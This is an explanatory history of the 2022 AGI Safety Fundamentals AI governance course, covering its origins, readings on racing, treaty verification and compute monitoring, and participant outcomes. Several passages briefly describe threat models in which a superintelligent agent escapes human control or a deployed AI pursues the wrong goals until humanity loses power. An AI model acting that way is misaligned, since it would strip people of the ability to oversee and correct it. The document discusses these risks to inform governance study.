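# The 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals AI Governance Curriculum

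## From reading groups to a governance course, 2020 to 2021

The AI Governance Curriculum is a public, week-by-week reading list for people who want to do research or policy work on advanced AI. Organisers of a Stanford group on existential risk designed it. From January 2022 it was the governance half of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that the effective altruism group in Cambridge, UK, had started a year earlier. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better.

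### What AI governance meant around 2020

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. When the people behind this course used the phrase, they were particularly worried about transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on society comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Alignment, a related subject, is the technical problem of making AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. Governance covered who builds the systems, under which rules, and how hard the builders are racing each other.

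Much of the vocabulary came from Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. His slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, described the task as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that early syllabuses assigned, noted that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within decades.

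Two years later, Dafoe (2020) published an essay with the same main title, in which he called the field new and relatively neglected. He was writing mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to how the far future goes, and especially to existential risks, meaning extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Many of them had come to the subject by thinking about a superintelligent agent that escapes human control. Dafoe took that scenario seriously but wanted a wider view. AI might arrive as an ecology of systems and services, with none dominant. Or it might resemble steam power and electricity, and change wages, surveillance and military power without producing anything much like an agent. He compared it to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change. He used the term structural risks for harms like these, which are hard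 to trace to anyone's negligence or malice.

A beginner who accepted Dafoe's view therefore needed some grasp of nuclear deterrence, competition policy and great power politics, as well as of AI itself.

The same essay gives a reason to train people. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written results, in the expertise, credibility and contacts that researchers build up and in the junior people they bring in. He thought any detailed plan for the international control of AI, drawn up many years ahead, was almost certain to fail, but that it would help to have competent people ready, with access to those in power. Attempts to control atomic weapons in 1945 and 1946 had depended on bargains, personalities and technical details that nobody could have planned for. The 80 per cent figure is only Dafoe's estimate, and as director of a research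 centre he had some interest in valuing research generously. But his argument explains why people with these worries would put effort into a course.

AI governance had few specialists to learn from. In its report for 2020, GovAI counted nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. It published one syllabus that year, on AI and China.

In July 2021, Michael Aird posted *Books and lecture series relevant to AI governance?* (MichaelA, 2021) on a forum, asking for material on a deliberately broad range of topics, including information security, espionage, the semiconductor industry, regulation, great power relations and the monitoring of treaties. He also gathered existing reading lists and syllabuses. He found about eighteen, not counting research agendas, and was surprised there were so many. He copied the collection into a comment under *List of AI safety courses and resources*,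 a course list by del Castillo, Leong and Woods. As far as he knew, nobody had yet produced a canonical textbook or online course. He ordered the lists roughly by how useful they would be to someone learning about AI governance, and put first a curriculum on AGI safety that was mostly about alignment.

So people lacked structure and company more than things to read. EA Oxford had tried to provide both with a reading group. Its members covered nine topics chosen by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, with two or three texts on each. They read for about two hours a week and talked for one. About five people came nearly every week, and perhaps ten people attended in total. One of them decided that AI governance was not the right career, which the organiser counted as a success. But the group recruited from people who had already taken two of EA Oxford's introductory programmes, so it did little for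 outsiders.

### The Cambridge reading group and the first rounds

Cambridge also had a discussion group on technical AI safety, the only regular event in the city for people interested in the subject. Members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it, but nobody had decided whether attendees needed to know machine learning. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts.

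In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge talked this over with Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who was then a PhD student at Cambridge. Ngo offered to curate a curriculum by choosing and ordering existing texts. An earlier project to build an AI safety course, RAISE, had set out to write its own material and had failed. Its organiser looked at the Cambridge course in November 2021 and was "honestly perplexed" that nobody around RAISE had thought of using existing readings. Ngo explained that he had borrowed the format from EA programmes at universities, had no time to write much, and had asked himself what would have helped him when he was starting out.

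A trial round ran for seven weeks between January and March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world signed up, and Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each led a group of five. The organisers hoped the ten would lead groups in later rounds. Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially.

Some people doubted that the course was a good idea. Many people already working in AI safety had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Others feared that teaching the concept of AGI would inspire students to build it. The organisers replied to the first group that self-teaching takes able people a lot of time and makes them likely to miss important ideas. They had a weaker reply to the second group, which was that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. One of the organisers later conceded that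 this reply had not satisfied everyone.

EA Cambridge opened applications for a second round in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50, but far more arrived. He gave the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, while a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that later took over the courses, remembered 230. Erwan thought lockdowns might partly explain the high number.

The organisers accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators to lead the weekly discussion groups. (Later announcements rounded these figures to 170 and 30, or to 150 and 25.) The round began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for people without the background. For seven weeks, participants read for about two hours a week and then met on Zoom for an hour and a half in groups of around five. Erwan and his helpers had ranked everyone by knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career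 stage, and grouped people with similar rankings. Five talks by researchers drew about 30 listeners each. Participants could then do an optional capstone project of their own choosing, which took about ten hours over four weeks.

About 120 participants, or 71 per cent, attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which is a good rate for a free online course. There is less evidence about what they got out of it, because only 83 people, just under half, filled in the feedback form. On average, respondents reported a 10 per cent rise in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety. They gave both the "before" and "after" figures at the end of the course, so the first relied on memory. Erwan preferred this because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment, but people who have just spent two months on a course may also be inclined to think it changed them. Some 42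 per cent of respondents had become more worried about AI and 5 per cent less worried, while about half had not changed their minds.

The median age was 24, and 82 per cent of those who answered were men. Erwan acknowledged that he had run too much of the programme himself, that the vague questions on the application form had probably kept out some good candidates who gave terse answers, and that a few discussion groups had dwindled to nothing.

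### Three weeks of governance

Some of that summer's applicants wanted to study governance rather than technical work. The organisers put together a short set of readings for them to replace the last three weeks, and kept the first four weeks the same for everyone. Three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance. The organisers did not publish how many people took this option, but if each of the three led one or two groups, the size of the groups suggests between 15 and 30. The feedback figures do not separate these people from the other participants.

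At least one participant was unimpressed with the governance reading and thought the "Governance of AI agenda", presumably Dafoe's from 2018, repeated intuitions and open questions instead of conveying knowledge. This is a fair criticism of using a research agenda as a textbook, since an agenda is a list of open questions. The choice of reading also suggests that there was little finished work to assign.

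The 2022 track was therefore the first full governance track, but the programme had begun teaching governance the summer before. At first, the 2022 round seemed likely to follow the same approach. Ngo announced it on 20 October 2021 with a revised alignment curriculum that covered governance only in its final week of reading. When someone asked under the announcement what the governance track would read, the reply gave a draft list to replace weeks five to seven.

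### Who designed the full curriculum

The replacement for that list came from Stanford. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration of faculty and students, began on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It ran a summer research programme for undergraduates, speaker events, and a class on preventing human extinction taught by professors Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards. By June 2022 it had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

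When EA Cambridge advertised for facilitators in December 2021, it credited the governance curriculum to SERI organisers working with Ngo, without naming the organisers. Erwan had publicly thanked a "Mauricio" for his hard work on the curriculum. This was probably Mauricio Baker, whom Aird's collection credits with SERI's AI governance reading list for summer 2021 and an earlier syllabus on the same topics. Two people named Mauricio are unlikely to have compiled governance readings for the same small Stanford group in the same year.

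*Mauricio Baker*, a staff biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is also consistent with this account. Baker earned a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science at Stanford. He then contracted for OpenAI's policy research team and spent two years at the think tank RAND before starting a doctorate at Oxford on how to oversee specialised AI hardware so that countries can cooperate on severe risks. On this evidence, he was a SERI organiser in 2021 and the main author of the curriculum. How much the other organisers wrote is unknown.

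Erwan mentioned AI governance researchers who were helping to finish the curriculum, but Ngo is the only collaborator whom EA Cambridge named. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* credits input from Ben Garfinkel, Haydn Belfield and Claire Boine, but that is a later version of the course, so they may not have been involved in 2021.

An earlier governance syllabus from 2021, apparently the one Baker made before the SERI list, shows the starting point. Its compiler had merged four older lists, one of them from Oxford. Five topics were more or less complete: an introduction, forecasting, AI and China, near-term versus long-term concerns, and American public opinion. The rest was a loose collection of links under a note that the remainder was "in flux". Parts of the syllabus were good, such as the forecasting week, which paired OpenAI's finding that the computing power behind leading models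 had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 with a reply by Garfinkel, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. But the syllabus had little on what governments might do about AI. The European Union's proposed AI law appeared only in a news story listed as optional reading, and career advice was limited to a couple of optional links. Someone has since added a warning at the top that the syllabus is old and "not that good".

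### The release in November 2021

By 29 November 2021 the full curriculum was out, and Ngo added a link to it in his own announcement. The governance course had a separate announcement on the EA Forum, *AI Governance Course*. A copy on the discussion site LessWrong, *AI Governance Fundamentals Curriculum and Application*, keeps the programme's first name in its title. The author, presumably Baker, later deleted most of the text as outdated but kept the reasons for the course. He wrote that many people were interested in the governance of transformative AI but that there was "no scalable introduction to the field", meaning one with substantial breadth and depth, context, accountability, and information about careers. Anecdotally, he added, even a few of those were hard to find.

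He offered no other evidence, but Aird's search suggests the same thing. The Oxford group is a partial exception, because it had a broad syllabus from someone who knew the field and a weekly meeting that made people do the reading. It was small, though, and left career advice to conversations afterwards. The summer round in Cambridge had just shown that volunteers could run dozens of such groups at once.

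*AI Governance Course* proposed a format close to the Cambridge one, with eight weeks of readings, facilitated discussions and speakers, followed by a four-week capstone project. Participants would spend two to four hours a week on it. The author called this an eleven-week course, so the two parts presumably overlapped by a week. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism still described the aim as providing an efficient way to gain the foundations for research or policy work on transformative AI.

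A reader commented on the announcement to ask whether there would be another round the next year. The reply was that there probably would be, yearly or more often, but that it was too early to commit before seeing how the first one went. The reply also suggested starting right away on whichever readings looked most interesting, since an extra six months could matter to someone considering a career change.

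## What the 2022 curriculum taught

*AI Governance Course* advertised eleven weeks, but eight weeks of reading and a four-week capstone project fit into that only if they overlap by a week. The governance organisers may have copied the alignment track's calendar, which would explain the total, since Ngo scheduled that track's eighth meeting, about projects, four weeks after the seventh.

### What survives of the reading list

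The announcement originally included a shortened curriculum, which its author later deleted. The full curriculum was in a separate document, which one reader found only by following links from a footnote. No complete copy from 2021 or 2022 has been found, so the order of the eight weeks is unknown.

*What are some helpful AI policy resources?*, a later guide for beginners, describes the curriculum as drawing on research up to 2022 to answer four questions: why people should start work on AI governance now, how AI could do harm on a large scale, who will do most to determine how it develops, and which strategic considerations and policies could influence those people and organisations.

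*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), one reader's copy of the list for a later round, gives a year for each reading. Six of the texts dated 2022 came from the course's own team, which signed its work as either BlueDot Impact or AI Safety Fundamentals, the programme's name from 2023. AI Safety Fundamentals wrote an essay on how a few bad decisions could cause a catastrophe. BlueDot Impact wrote a primer on governments and cooperation, and *AI governance needs technical work*, which describes jobs for engineers. The other three are career guides. The team's website also hosted a case for alignment research, apparently by Daniel Eth.

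If the dates are right, none of these was in the curriculum released in November 2021, at least in finished form. The team presumably added them during 2022, but the year alone does not show whether participants in the January round read them.

Dafoe's research agenda is older. Perrin Walker of TYPE III Audio recorded two of its sections, on international security and "ideal governance", for AGI Safety Fundamentals under the label "Week 4". The list for the third quarter of 2023 has the agenda in week 7, so the recording probably follows an earlier list, most likely one from 2022. The agenda could also have been in the November 2021 version. The earlier syllabus from that year assigned nine pages from near the beginning of the agenda.

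The table sorts these texts by subject under the four questions. Only Dafoe's has a week number that probably dates from 2022.

| Question | Text | Author and year | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why work on this now? | *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (two sections, "Week 4"; also relevant to strategy) | Dafoe, 2018 | The stakes are very high, leaders want advice, and few scholars study the subject |
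| What are the large-scale risks? | *Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem* | AI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | A harmful decision by one organisation may be enough for a catastrophe |
| What are the large-scale risks? | *The Need for Work on Technical AI Alignment* | Daniel Eth, 2022 | Advanced AI could act against its designers' goals unless researchers learn to control it |
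| Which actors matter? | *Overviews of Some Basic Models of Governments and International Cooperation* | BlueDot Impact, 2022 | Domestic politics and the incentives of states limit which agreements are possible |
| Which strategies and tools are there? | *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* | BlueDot Impact, 2022 | Someone has to build the means of enforcing rules on AI |
| None of the four (careers) | Guides to AI strategy research, US AI policy and European AI policy | Course team, 2022 | Where and how to find work |

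### Why one developer might be enough

AI Safety Fundamentals began the essay on global vulnerability by observing that a minority of decision makers could cause a catastrophe by choosing badly, and perhaps even a single well-intentioned organisation could. Some researchers think humanity could permanently lose power if one organisation deployed a highly capable AI that pursued the wrong goals. The same might happen if many businesses, though still a small share of the total, deployed somewhat less capable AIs with the wrong goals.

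The team argued that this matters because some of those able to do such harm might do it. One reason is that it is hard to tell whether an advanced system is safe, so some organisations could honestly conclude that a dangerous one is fine. Another is "winner-take-all" competition. If the first developer to deploy gets large gains and the rest get nothing, those who are behind have little to lose by cutting corners.

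The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will deploy a catastrophic system by mistake. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty developers it is about 64 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real developers' mistakes would not be independent, because developers read the same research and run similar tests. Each additional developer therefore adds less risk than if mistakes were independent.

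*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with a real case, the horsepox genome. One team synthesised and published it, making the decision for everyone, although other researchers might have refrained because of the danger of biological weapons. The paper studies groups whose members share a goal but have different information. In such a group, things can go wrong even if nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic member can act alone.

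The more doubtful premise is that one deployment would be enough. In Dafoe's ecology of AI systems, a dangerous system would have to contend with other systems, and with companies and governments that want to stop it. The 40 per cent would then be the chance of a serious accident, which might not become a catastrophe. The argument also makes it tempting to keep advanced AI in very few hands, though Dafoe's agenda, on the same course, lists an oligopolistic world market and stronger totalitarian governments among the risks of AI.

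### Dafoe on races and ideals

Dafoe divided the field into three areas of research. The technical landscape covers what AI can do and what inputs it needs. AI politics covers how firms, governments, researchers and the public deal with one another. AI ideal governance covers the institutions people would create if they could choose freely. The "Week 4" recording includes the security section of the politics part, which covers rivalry between states, followed by the part on ideal governance.

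One of the dangers Dafoe listed is a race in which developers sacrifice safety to win. One measure of the pressure to do so is how much a little more effort raises a competitor's chance of winning while the rival's effort stays the same. Extra effort makes no difference in a lottery, and almost none to a competitor who is far ahead or hopelessly behind. When two competitors are level, a little extra effort can decide the result, so each has a strong reason to take time and money away from safety.

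On this account, a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. BlueDot Impact taught a version of this idea in its 2023 course, which discussed whether a cautious group of countries could gain a lead and use it to reduce risks. However, a leader may not know how far ahead it is, and its efforts to extend the lead may prompt a rival to try harder.

### Why states find it hard to agree

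The course team's own primer gave beginners tools for thinking about these questions. BlueDot Impact collected short videos on how governments work, coordination problems and international security, told readers to watch only those on unfamiliar topics, and then applied the ideas to AI.

The most useful of these ideas is the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. In a simple example, two countries can each hold back on dangerous AI or race ahead. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how many points a country gets by racing alone.

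If a country gets 4 points for racing while the other holds back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred the 3 points they would each get if neither raced. Promises do not help here, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races.

If racing alone brings only 2 points, the game is an assurance game. Each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. Let q be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 3q points on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so holding back is better whenever q is above one half. Each country has to convince the other that it is more likely than not to keep its word, but neither needs to make threats. BlueDot Impact likewise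 concluded that countries in an assurance game have reason to send credible signals of cooperation.

It is unclear which game describes AI, and the answer depends partly on what the players believe. A government that thinks unsafe AI would destroy the winner too is in something like the assurance game, while one that thinks the danger is exaggerated expects to gain by racing.

BlueDot Impact also described obstacles that the simple games leave out. A country may refuse a deal that benefits both sides because it cares more about its position relative to a rival than about its own gains. A developer that promises to share the benefits of AI may break the promise once it has won. The team speculated that jointly controlled AI projects could help, since institutions that share power are an unusually robust way to bind parties to their commitments. It was more hopeful about detecting cheating,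 which should be easier because major governments have large intelligence services and a company or country would struggle to hide a globally significant AI project from them.

The primer is most concrete on American politics. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a formal treaty needs 67. The team concluded that any major measure would need support from both parties, and that advocates might have to settle for narrow rules on the riskiest activities. This is a sound rough guide, but the treaty figure makes international cooperation look harder than it sometimes is, because American presidents make many international agreements without sending them to the Senate as treaties.

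History gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, which the 2023 list dates to that year, collects case studies. Paul Scharre argues in an excerpt that countries keep to bans mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. During the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but not against enemies that could have answered with gas. Scharre also thinks simple rules last longer than complicated ones. "No gas" was easy to understand, but limits on bombing civilians were not, and they collapsed.

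In the curriculum's case studies, nuclear weapons are the hopeful example of limiting a technology's spread. In 1960 John F. Kennedy worried that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have them by the end of 1964, but in 2023 only nine did. Governments had used export controls, alliances, sanctions and inspections to keep the number down. But according to the same case studies, AI is harder to control because private companies develop it, it is already spread across the economy, and training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests.

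*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* presents a stronger objection. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The nuclear powers limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons but did not give up their own. If this reading of history is right, a treaty under which the leading countries all hold back would be new, and a beginner who had learned only the game theory might not realise that.

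### A week on international agreements

No week's reading list survives in full from 2022, but one from the third quarter of 2023 does. It covers international agreements, and the primer was one of its four core readings, which together took about 100 minutes. Ben Garfinkel's *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021) was another, so half of the core readings already existed in 2022. The other two were the historical case studies and a proposal by Yonadav Shavit for checking compliance with rules on training large AI models.

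The readings fit together well if one begins with the primer, which explains why two countries that would both like to be careful might still race, and why each needs evidence of what the other is doing. The historical cases show how inspectors and export controls supplied such evidence for nuclear material. But an inspector who looks inside a data centre could learn military or commercial secrets. Garfinkel writes about cryptography, which is relevant because some techniques let one party prove a fact about its data without revealing the data. Shavit proposes that inspectors could monitor the computing power used for large training runs.

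The surviving copy of the list has no discussion questions. The full alignment curriculum had discussion prompts, exercises and project ideas, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), and facilitators used the prompts in the sessions. The governance groups probably had similar prompts. The primer contains plenty to debate, such as which of the two games AI development resembles, or whether governments could hide a large project from each other's spies.

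### Engineers for treaties

Shavit's proposal is an example of what the course team called technical work in AI governance, meaning work that needs technical expertise and improves AI's prospects mainly by helping rules and agreements succeed. The team wanted people to know about this option because many assumed they had to choose between technical alignment research and non-technical policy work.

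BlueDot Impact reasoned that a rule about AI works only if someone can catch violators and penalise or stop them. Governments and companies will accept only enforcement methods that are affordable and do not expose their secrets. Adequate methods did not yet exist, so engineers would have to develop them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on a wide range of equipment to check compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

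Several of the suggestions involve hardware. A device on a network switch could identify unusually large training runs, so that regulators could leave smaller developers alone. Chips could count their own computations, which would let an agency track how much computing power each organisation uses. A "dead man's switch" could interrupt dangerous development early in a training run. Inspectors could find secret data centres by applying machine learning to satellite images, or by looking for the heat and electromagnetic signals that chips give off.

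The team also recommended information security as a way to reduce the pressure to race. A developer who fears that someone will steal a model and deploy it first may release the model in a hurry, with little testing, and better security would remove that reason to rush. The team also suggested technical standards. If researchers find good safety methods, regulators can refer to standards that include them, and companies may be able to agree on limits to their competition without breaking antitrust law.

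One expert estimated that only the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people were working on such things with the largest risks in mind. In April 2023 the team guessed that the number had risen to between 18 and 25, mostly because two organisations, ARC Evals and Epoch, had hired people to evaluate models and forecast progress. The team still counted five or fewer hardware engineers.

One reader, a software engineer who had moved into AI policy, agreed with the main argument but asked who would use these tools. A chip that lets a regulator stop a reckless company could also let a government stop one it dislikes. The reader thought engineers should ask about this before building anything. The author agreed that the text left such matters out. Technical readers had seemed likely to have limited interest in governance, the author explained, and to be thinking about the effects of their work already.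 This is a weak reason for the omission in a text assigned on a governance course.

Another reader supported the argument by citing the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which sensors at missile factories helped the United States and the Soviet Union check on each other. But the same reader mentioned talks on a nuclear test ban, where engineers had delayed progress by wanting a better monitoring system than the politics required. Opponents could then complain that the treaty's guarantees were not good enough.

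Later researchers have largely agreed that the work is necessary. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a 2024 position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, argued that governments could not put their proposed regulations into effect without targeted technical research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a talk by a GovAI researcher, defines the area as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Wasil and five co-authors (2024) studied agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and on export controls, and stressed robust verification. It is less certain that engineers can deliver such verification for advanced AI, and *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that some of the problems may have no technical solution.

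### What the selection favoured

Ngo had built the alignment curriculum almost entirely from existing texts, but the governance team found this harder. AI Safety Fundamentals explained that many people had written about AI governance with catastrophes in mind but that their writings were scattered, so the essay on vulnerability was an attempt to combine them. The overview of technical jobs also drew on conversations with researchers and on earlier writing about particular kinds of work. The team seems to have written its own introductions when it could find texts on parts of a topic but no introduction to the whole.

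The course's own texts are a poor sample of the whole reading list, because the team had no need to write about a subject that somebody else had already covered well. These texts concentrate on extreme risks, relations between states and the enforcement of rules, and none is mainly about discrimination, jobs or public opinion. The 2021 syllabus gave one week to American public opinion and another to the relation between near-term and long-term concerns. It is unknown whether the 2022 course kept either week.

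Some of the curriculum's emphasis is still clear. The later description of the curriculum refers to large-scale risks, and the primer has a heading for the government of the United States but none for those of China or the European Union. The European career guide only partly makes up for this. By contrast, the first of the four kinds of extreme risk listed in Dafoe (2022) is inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, including the possibility that workers lose so much bargaining power that democracy suffers. These risks are also large-scale, but they don't require a rogue AI.

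A Toronto group that used the curriculum described it in *AI governance high energy reading group 3* as suitable for beginners and busy people, with a preference for relatively short readings. Short readings let participants cover arms control and the United States Senate in a few hours a week, but left little time for the details of either. Someone who wanted to work on export controls, for example, would have had to learn most of the subject afterwards.

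## The first round, January to March 2022, and its results

EA Cambridge ran the alignment and governance tracks side by side from January to March 2022. The alignment track was for people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research, and the governance track was for people considering a career in policy or governance. Anyone in any country could apply until 15 December 2021. EA Cambridge counted this as the programme's third round. BlueDot Impact called it the second in a later study of the alignment track, presumably leaving out the trial with ten group leaders.

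### Running the groups

Participants met online by default, though EA Cambridge offered in-person groups where it could arrange them. Each group had about six participants and one facilitator. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (Jamie B, 2022), Jamie Bernardi, who ran the alignment track with one colleague, described how the organisers formed the groups. One program clustered people with similar backgrounds. Another took about 50 of them at a time and sorted them into groups based on when they had said they were free. A lot of manual work remained. Forming the groups took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks, and finding another group for people who could not make their usual time took five to ten hours a week after that.

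EA Cambridge offered each facilitator £800 for about four hours of work a week over eight weeks, or £25 an hour. Another notice listed the work as two to three hours a week, which would make the hourly rate higher. Facilitators had to know at least half of the readings or ideas in one of the two curricula and be able to summarise them. They did not need experience leading discussions, because EA Cambridge could train them and would give them a weekly guide with discussion prompts.

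Half is a modest requirement for someone who has to answer newcomers' questions, but the organisers may not have been able to ask for more, because they were short of facilitators, as they had expected. BlueDot Impact recalled sending last-minute messages to people in its network to ask whether they were interested in facilitating or knew anyone who might be. The organisers offered 342 people a place on the alignment track, which would make 57 groups of six if everyone accepted, compared with 33 groups across both subjects the previous summer.

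The governance track may have had a harder time finding facilitators, since few of the summer's facilitators had specialised in governance, but it may also have needed fewer.

BlueDot Impact's other complaints about 2022 also concern the alignment track, but some probably apply to the governance track too, since the same small team likely ran both. The organisers did not know whether people were doing the readings or who came to each session. Facilitators could report attendance on a form after each meeting, but the form was clunky and they usually ignored it. Two people spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one person then worked full-time on logistics for three months, which left little time for events or for helping the keenest participants.

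It is less clear that the complaints about teaching apply to the governance track. BlueDot Impact described the 2022 alignment curriculum as a static list of resources, and its discussion plans as a few open-ended prompts. EA Cambridge had promised the weekly guide to facilitators on both tracks, but no copy of the governance prompts has been found. The team did add its own essays to the governance reading list, apparently during 2022. But in May 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *AI strategy career pipeline*, complained that the programme had not improved or updated its governance curriculum much, and that nobody else had made and shared a better one.

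### No headcount for governance

Nobody seems to have published the number of people who took the governance track. The 342 offers, from 450 applications, were for the alignment track only. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says that it launched its first AI safety course in 2022 with 400 participants, and dates its expansion into governance to 2023, so the 400 could cover one track or both. Subtracting the 342 offers from the 400 would not give the number of governance participants, because some people who get an offer never turn up and the 400 looks rounded.

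Jamie B gave a larger figure closer to the time, writing in August 2022 that the programme had grown from 15 participants to 230 and then to 520, without breaking the numbers down by track. The 230 must be the number of applicants to the summer round, many of whom the organisers turned down, so the 520 may also include applicants who never took part.

### Capstone projects

After the weeks of reading, participants could do a capstone project. Many people in the summer round had wanted more time for theirs, a collaborator, or more help from someone who knew the subject. EA Cambridge therefore planned to let people work in teams and take longer than four weeks, and to hold more check-in meetings and a final showcase. It also hoped to get established organisations to mentor a few projects and to find funding for the most promising ones. It is unclear how much of this happened, and no governance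 project from the round has been found.

Governance participants got some help choosing what to do next. Week 7 of their track included a 2021 overview of organisations relevant to long-term AI governance. Michael Aird pointed job seekers to that overview in *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?* (2022). For research topics, Aird recommended a public list of ideas but warned that the arguments for some were weak, at least for someone concerned mainly with existential risk. A beginner with a few weeks to spare would have found it hard to tell which ones.

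### What became of the alignment participants

The only systematic evidence of what people did after the round comes from the alignment track. BlueDot Impact estimated that 18 of the 342 people it accepted, or 5 per cent, were already working on AI safety at the time. It based this on their application forms, which included their CVs or LinkedIn profiles, AI safety experience and career plans. It surveyed alumni in January 2024 and searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It concluded that 123 were now doing such work more or less full-time, which is 36 per cent of 342, though the published figure is 37.

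The increase is 105 people. When they applied, 85 of them already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot Impact credits the course with helping these 85 find good roles sooner and do more in them, which may well be true, but the evidence is their own survey answers. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they intended to do something else or had not planned a career. BlueDot Impact compared their plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be working in AI safety without the course. In the conclusion of the same write-up, it gives the number as 20 rather than "most" of the 20.

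The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is about £7,500 for each of the 20 people, or about £10,000 each if "most of the 20" means 15 and nearly £13,700 if it means 11. These sums leave out the participants' time. At five hours a week for eight weeks, 342 people would have spent more than 13,000 hours on the course, or over seven years of full-time work. Even £13,700 is not much to pay for someone who goes on to spend years in a field, provided that the course is the reason they are there.

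BlueDot Impact had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the course mattered. The organisers could have looked up the 108 applicants they rejected in the same way. Those applicants would have been an imperfect comparison, since the organisers presumably had reasons to reject them, but if a third of them had also ended up in AI safety, the course would look much less important. People who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested in the subject, whatever they write about their careers. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the course and the survey, after which AI was constantly in the news and there were more jobs in AI safety. Some of the 20 might have changed direction in 2023 even without the course.

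The "before" and "after" numbers also come from different sources, application forms for the first and a survey and web search for the second, so part of the rise could reflect a more thorough search. The web search could have missed people who do not advertise their work. BlueDot Impact did not report how many alumni answered the survey, and those who did may have wanted to please the people who had taught them for free.

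These percentages don't apply to the governance track, whose participants read different texts and, perhaps most importantly, were looking for different jobs. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2023 that early-career support in AI strategy and governance was weaker than usual, with no summer research programmes that year from three organisations he named and as few job openings as ever. He thought that SERI MATS, a recent mentoring programme, had helped dramatically in alignment. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied that GovAI accepted about 5 per cent of applicants to its summer fellowship and was rejecting people who seemed really promising. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thought the shortage of permanent posts after the fellowships was a bigger bottleneck.

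A governance participant in 2022 could therefore have learned as much as an alignment participant and still had a worse chance of finding work. However, governance graduates could also take ordinary government jobs, which a search for work motivated by AI safety might miss. Without a follow-up of the governance track, it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

### Was it the reading or the discussion?

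Stein-Perlman had also mentioned that the governance course had not run for some time. Will Aldred, who had facilitated it in early 2022, replied that people should not wait for the next round, because the curriculum provided about 90 per cent of the course's value and anyone could start reading it now. Aldred acknowledged that the discussions and support might have improved since then, but thought the advice would hold even if the curriculum provided only half the value.

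A participant in the governance track put the share even higher, attributing more than 95 per cent of the value to the reading, but did not say which round they had taken. The participant strongly agreed with Aird, who had recommended the track as an unusually good way for most people to learn about AI risk and governance, and had suggested working through the reading list independently when the course was not running. The participant wanted people to feel that they could study on their own, and did not mean to criticise the discussions. At least one person did study the public governance list independently, and rated many of the texts very highly.

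The organisers thought the groups mattered more than this. A weekly meeting gives people a reason to finish the reading and introduces them to others who may later tell them about a job or work with them on a project. As evidence, they reported completion rates of close to 80 per cent for AGI Safety Fundamentals and about 75 per cent on average across BlueDot Impact's courses, compared with about 20 per cent for large open online courses.

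The comparison with open online courses makes the programme look better than it was, because anyone can join an open course with a click, and many do so out of curiosity, while these participants had filled in an application form and been selected. The organisers also cannot have had a reliable completion rate for early 2022, because they did not know who was attending. Still, the summer round also had reasonably good attendance, so a large difference is believable.

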